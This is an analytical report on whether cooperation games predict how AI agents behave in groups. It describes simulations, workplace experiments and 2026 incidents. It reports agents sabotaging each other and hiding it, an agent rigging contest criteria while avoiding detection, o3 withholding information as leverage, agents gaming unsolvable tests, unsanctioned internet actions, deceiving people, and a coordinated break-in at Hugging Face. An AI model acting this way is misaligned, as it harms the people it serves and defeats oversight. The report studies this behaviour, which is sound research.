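A two-player score can't show this decline. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 doubles and is divided among all *n* players, so the contributor gets back 2/*n*. With two players, the contributor gets back the full 1 and loses nothing. The loss is 0.50 with four players and about 0.97 with 64. The group gains 2 in every case, but the individual's reason to contribute almost disappears as the group grows.

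Two-player games also can't show how many others must cooperate before an agent will. In groups of four, the typical public-spirited strategy from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cooperated only if all three others had just cooperated, while the typical ones from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were closer to needing just one. With a single partner, both rules mean "cooperate if the partner did", so the models would look identical.

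Scores for individual models don't capture the effect of users imitating each other. If half of the users are public-spirited, a random group of four consists entirely of such users one time in 16. These groups do well, and others copy them. For a group of 64, the chance is 1 in 2⁶⁴, so this practically never happens, and the most successful users are those who exploit a mixed group. Other users then switch to copy them, although the models themselves don't become more selfish during the simulation. Even a perfect measurement of every model's disposition would therefore not have been enough to forecast the outcome.

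Willis and colleagues present these results as a sign of risk, not a prediction. The agents can't communicate, build a reputation or exclude anyone, and the outcome is sensitive to how strongly success drives imitation. Larger groups still did worse when Willis and colleagues varied that strength. The study isolates the effect of group size unusually well because it includes few other factors.

### One river, several simulations

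Even in a more detailed simulated world, the designer must decide how the inhabitants make choices. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, tested how much this decision matters. They simulated nine farming households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, that decided each year for 100 years how many fields to irrigate. Water taken upstream was lost to farmers downstream and to the fish in the lake at the river's end.

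The river, the crops and the fish followed the same equations throughout, but the households decided in different ways:

- With fixed rules based on past harvests and expected water, upstream households lived from farming, and those downstream had periods of fishing.
- With a language model playing each farmer, activity looked somewhat similar, but downstream households ran up debts.
- With a language model that first reduced the situation to small games and then chose moves in them, downstream households often stopped all activity and sank deeper into debt. The models kept choosing to irrigate at least some fields, even when they couldn't afford to.
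- With games that an expert had refined and a program solved, only three upstream households avoided debt. After the expert added a tax on water use to the payoffs, all households kept both farming and fishing.

Telling the language models to be altruistic changed the results, but never enough to sustain the mixed economy. A planner who ran only one of these simulations might conclude, depending on which one, that the basin needs a tax, that downstream farmers will turn to fishing, or that they will be ruined. Shi and colleagues used real data on water flow, but they compared the simulations with each other and not with what real farmers did. The flow data therefore give no reason to trust one set of simulated farmers over another.

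### What the added detail costs

Richer simulations are expensive to repeat, and scores based on few runs are imprecise. GPT-4o survived 8 of 15 runs in GovSim, which is compatible with a true survival rate from about 27% to 79%. Distinguishing a true rate of 53% from one of 40% would take more than 200 runs per model. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents, the number of runs survived fell from 8 to 5, which could easily be chance.

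Open conversation also needs a grader. GPT-4-turbo sorted GovSim's messages into categories, and one of the researchers agreed with its choice on 72 out of 100. In Xie and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 graded every player's reasoning and messages, including its own. A model that writes in a style the grader rates highly could score better without treating anyone better. Counting fish avoids this problem but can't distinguish a considerate agent from one that is bad at fishing.

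Extra detail may also add noise. If an agent's survival depends on a random event card or on one misread message in the second month, two runs of the same model will differ for reasons unrelated to its disposition. More runs would average this out, but they wouldn't correct a detail that pushes every run in the wrong direction, such as a payment for leaving money in the pool when the real setting has no such payment.

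GovSim and its descendants are still proxies, because their agents are told how the resource grows and asked for a number. A simulation is more trustworthy than a matrix game when it includes the features that drive behaviour in the target setting. The surest way to check is to compare its forecasts with what happens there. For example, a company could run its own agents, with their actual instructions and tools, on a copy of its job scheduler. The simulation is worth running if the agents that hoard capacity on the copy also hoard it on the real system a month later, and a ten-minute game fails to identify them.

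## Agents sharing a workplace, in experiments and incidents

An agent at work has an assignment, some tools and often colleagues it didn't choose. Nobody tells it what it would gain by cooperating, or sometimes even that the colleagues exist. Anthropic published several experiments of this kind in August 2026, in the same report as its pricing game.

### Three assignments for one server

In one experiment, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same server software in another programming language. Each had a different target language, so only one could succeed, and at first none of them knew about the others. They had four hours. Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model and sorted the endings into four groups:

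- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all agents but one refused to carry on.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Unsettled:** none of these happened.

Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work and hide their actions. The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. For Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs of two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With 120 runs, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 is about 94% to 99%, so chance can't explain the gap. But every run used the same kind of assignment, and the models might rank differently on a different kind.

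The four groups also describe only how each run ended. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to decide. In some Mythos runs, though, one agent won by force first, then restored the others' access and negotiated. Mythos 5 would therefore score worse if every use of force were counted than if only the endings were.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to find out which language performed best. One agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour its own language, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers gave up what their users had asked for, apparently without consulting them. A truce between agents can therefore be a poor result for the people they work for. A matrix game can't show this, because its players don't act for anyone else.

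### Which game the conflict resembles

If each agent can either press on or back down, the matching game depends on what the agents want, since Anthropic gave them no payoffs. If they mainly want a working server, endless conflict is the worst outcome, worse than backing down alone, as in Chicken. If they care only about finishing in their own language, backing down alone is the worst outcome, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because fighting on leaves some chance of success. One Mythos Preview agent weighed the risk that locking the others out would harm real colleagues against the risk that endless conflict would make the server unusable. Neither game includes the option of asking a human.

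Both of the older models scored high in Affonso's matrix games, where Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of all. Anthropic found that these two models behaved worst when sharing a server, although anyone going by their scores would have expected them to share it peacefully. Without scores for Mythos 5 and the other newer models, nobody can tell how well the games would have ranked all the models.

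Affonso's more detailed figures fit the conflict better. Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. If two copies follow this rule and each has just seen the other defect, the chance that at least one of them cooperates in the next round is

1 − 0.955² ≈ 0.09,

so on average it takes about 11 rounds before either makes a peaceful move. On the server, the first apparent attack was presumably an accident, since an agent could overwrite a colleague's work without knowing that the colleague existed. A model that retaliates after almost every defection would then start a feud over a misunderstanding.

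This explanation came after the result, and Mythos 5 may retaliate just as readily in games. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which some moves go wrong by accident would be a better test. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 resumed cooperating when it knew that its partner sometimes made mistakes. The agents on the server had to think of that possibility themselves.

### When copies make the same choice

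Behavior in the game matched behavior in the workplace more closely in Anthropic's experiments on conformity. Agents that could talk to each other during a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Agents doing ordinary work also made very similar choices. When 30 copies of a model began a software project together, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, though they could have chosen any name. Two agents picked at random would match at least (18 × 17)/(30 × 29) ≈ 35% of the time. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

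This uniformity is most harmful when a resource is scarce. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

In this case, the game would have given a useful warning about groups of copies, but not about the model's selfishness. Copies that choose alike could also all decide to wait their turn, and the theory of correlated copies gives them a reason to cooperate. Anthropic reports no cooperation rates for the Prisoner's Dilemma and gives figures for only one run of the queue, so the match between the game and the queue is only rough. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and come from different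 developers.

### Unwilling or unable

An agent that floods a queue may be greedy, or it may not understand how its requests affect the other agents. In any rich environment, unwillingness and inability can look the same. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a simulated workplace to separate the two in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*

Ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, spread among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request and send pieces as often as they like at no cost, and senders keep their own copies. An agent's revenue and the company's total revenue are

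*R*ᵢ = *r* × (tasks that agent *i* submits) and *W* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*₁₀,

where *r* is the revenue from one task. The prompt tells every agent to maximise *W*. Sending a requested piece leaves the sender's own revenue unchanged and helps the recipient finish a task. This is not a social dilemma, because withholding gains the agent nothing.

With perfect cooperation, a task takes two rounds, so the agents can finish about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks. Scripted agents finished 204. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of that, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%.

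To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the program requests every missing piece for the agents. If the group still does badly, the agents are probably not sending what others ask for. In the other, the program answers every request truthfully, so poor results suggest that the agents don't ask for the right pieces or don't submit finished tasks. The table shows the results as a share of what the scripted agents achieved.

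| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to help but bad at the rest of the job. o3 could do the job almost perfectly when it didn't need answers from other copies of itself. Its private notes also suggest that it was unwilling to help. It mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in theirs. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". When Yadav and colleagues gave senders a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information,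 o3's output almost tripled.

They also classify o3-mini as unwilling, but the evidence is weaker. Its output fell by two thirds when the program took over the requests, although this should have made its job easier. With nothing automated, o3-mini had answered about 95% of requests, though the appendix gives 70.5% for what seem to be the same runs. Only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. The large number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. Agents still had to submit their own tasks in this version, and o3-mini submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces. o3 submitted only 43%, so inability may also explain part of its poor result. Automating one side cleanly separates unwillingness from inability only if it doesn't make the rest of the job harder.

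A commons game might not have identified o3 as unhelpful. In Borah's game with equal players, groups of o3 agents sustained the shared pool in every run, but they had a selfish reason to, since they would have earned nothing from an empty pool. In the workplace that Yadav and colleagues studied, an agent has no stake in whether the other agents finish their tasks.

Changing the number of rounds to 10 or 30 mostly preserved the models' ranking, but doubling the number of agents changed it more. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 46% of the scripted result to about 20%, below two models it had beaten in groups of ten, though these estimates are rough. Yadav and colleagues also found no relationship between general capability and performance, but they had only eight models, and with so few, a correlation must exceed 0.71 to be statistically significant.

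Groups can also fail to share information without any agent meaning to withhold it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

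A high success rate on a group task can also make agents look more cooperative than they are. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together and measured how many of their proposed code changes ended up in the shared version. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did badly because their changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did well, but mostly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high success rate with substantial work on shared files.

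### Agents that found each other

Researchers put the agents together in these experiments, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found each other during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

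About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in about five days. Roughly 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents soon divided up the work. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents developed conventions for pausing shared work and vetoing plans, and some began signing their messages after one accidentally impersonated another.

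The agents didn't always coordinate well. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an agent's complaint that others had ignored its requests to pause.

Most of the agents wanted to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve as intended. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Relative to their number, the unsolved tasks came up

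(0.93/198)/(0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as often as the others. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had a larger allowance for reasoning.

A smaller case at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) became public the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and agents in later runs found and used accounts it had left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that an agent left written instructions for the others. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that agents sometimes took each other for competitors and sometimes for copies of themselves.

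The same model, Mythos 5, had ended nearly all of Anthropic's server conflicts in a truce. It cooperated with other agents both there and in AISI's test, but in AISI's test it also tried to deceive real people. Anthropic said in September that it still planned to assess that incident.

### Giving up a task for the group

Some of the agents on OpenAI's message board ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. The results could help the others, but the agent running the experiment would often be gone before it could use them. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. Wijk and colleagues describe several cases:

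- One agent got permission for an experiment on the condition that it accepted "permadeath", and went ahead.
- Another promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that the result would save hundreds of others, and it eventually seems to have agreed.
- A third still had a very large budget and doubted that ending its run was worthwhile. Others pressed it, and it concluded that the sacrifice was "rational".
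- A fourth had invented a way to send information back to the board after its own run ended. It removed its own version shortly before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high for the likely benefit to the others.

Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents tried to free-ride on the work of others. In Yadav and colleagues' workplace, o3 often withheld information it could have shared without losing anything, even though it had instructions to cooperate. Later OpenAI models on the message board, by contrast, shared their discoveries without being told to by a person.

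How generous a sacrifice is depends on what the agent gives up. Suppose it has a chance *q* of completing its own task and will lose that chance by running an experiment. The result would raise the chances of *n* other agents by Δ each. If the agent values another's success *w* times as much as its own, the experiment is worthwhile when

*w* × *n* × Δ > *q*, or *w* > *q*/(*n*Δ).

If 300 other agents each gain one percentage point, *n*Δ is 3. An agent with a 50% chance of success would then have to value another agent's success at least 17% as much as its own. If its chance is only 2%, 0.7% is enough.

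Many of the volunteers were in the second position. They had seen a solution obtained by cheating and wrongly believed the grader would disqualify them for it. The agent with the large budget reasoned that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero". These cases show that agents may give up their runs for others, but are weak evidence that they valued those others highly.

The evidence about motives is also indirect. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although Sol had taken part in the incident. They caught Sol making errors and warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents. An agent's written reasoning also may not give the real cause of its choice.

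### Rival explanations

One explanation is that the agents were pursuing their own scores and used the board because it helped. This fits the large share of unsolvable tasks. Wijk and colleagues also had Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the break-in during its busiest hour. Sol classified 97 as interested in the test's scoring system and only 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to run an experiment whose results it would never see, even if its prospects were close to zero.

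OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of communicating came from training. It trains models to delegate work and exchange information through an official tool, and it found rare cases in which agents without the tool improvised a channel during training. Serious cases became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model. Such training could explain why agents looked for each other and cooperated so readily. It would best explain the sacrifices if it had rewarded agents for the success of a whole group, but OpenAI doesn't say that it did.

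Agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to attack an outside company, then continued when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The recruiters' success fits this explanation. But some of the early volunteers seem to have acted without pressure, and the fourth agent in the list weighed the benefits for itself and decided against the risk.

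Sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University suggests excessive agreeableness as one cause, according to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). He also suggests that models may have picked up patterns of solidarity and self-sacrifice from human writing. Those patterns may have contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude models that fought over a server had presumably learned from similar writing.

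The agents on the board may not have been typical either. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, argues that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the break-in took part in it, but agents that had never looked for a way to cheat might have refused.

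Several of these explanations could be true at once. Researchers could test them with harmless tasks on a closed system by independently varying an agent's own chance of success, the number of others who would benefit, and whether anyone asks it to volunteer. If agents comply with requests regardless of the benefit, obedience is the better explanation. If they volunteer without being asked, and do so more often when more agents would benefit, they probably give some weight to the group. Repeating the experiment with versions of one model trained with and without teamwork would show how much that training matters.

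### What an incident can establish

One well-documented incident is enough to show that agents in separate runs can coordinate, or that they can give up their own task for others. It is much weaker evidence of how often they do so, because investigators study incidents where something went wrong, and few people report runs where agents ignored each other.

In OpenAI's incident, the 1,200 agents on the board were about 1% to 6% of the total, if "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 100,000. But they read the same messages and copied each other, so they are far from 1,200 independent observations. The repeated appearance of message boards is better evidence that this wasn't a fluke. OpenAI wiped an earlier board when it rebuilt the affected system in early July. Within about a day of the tests restarting, agents had set up a new channel, and a few hours later an agent that didn't know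 about it started the main board.

The conditions were also unusual, since the agents had impossible tasks, some had enormous budgets, and they ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT set-up and instructions could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. A cooperation score for the model alone would not reflect this effect.

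AISI's figures have a clearer denominator. Of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, one involved GPT-5.6 Sol and nine involved Mythos 5, or 21% of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. But most of the unsanctioned actions had nothing to do with collaboration, and some runs influenced others. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

### Whether any game had given a warning

No published game score appears to have indicated that these models in particular were likely to coordinate across separate runs. Anderson finds that developers' published safety reports barely test how agents behave in groups. Apart from some basic tests of group capabilities for Opus 5, he found only one test, Vending-Bench Arena. GPT-5.6 Sol broke its own price agreement there, which hardly suggests that it would share its discoveries freely. However, its rivals in the July round came from other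 developers, while the agents on the message board were mostly copies of one model.

The experiment that came closest to a warning was by Fish and colleagues, who found in 2024 that pricing agents could keep prices high without exchanging messages. Agents could clearly still coordinate without official channels. Kundu and colleagues published their finding that many models cooperate with similar partners only in August 2026, after the incidents, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was an exception to it. Written analyses of risk contained more direct warnings. Hammond and colleagues warned in a 2025 report, which Anderson cites, that groups of agents could combine or collude in dangerous ways.

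Standard matrix games are poor at detecting this behaviour. The tester pairs the players, so a game can't show whether an agent would look for partners or recruit them. A Prisoner's Dilemma also has no third party who suffers when the players cooperate. An agent that joined the break-in because its peers wanted help could therefore have scored well on cooperation.
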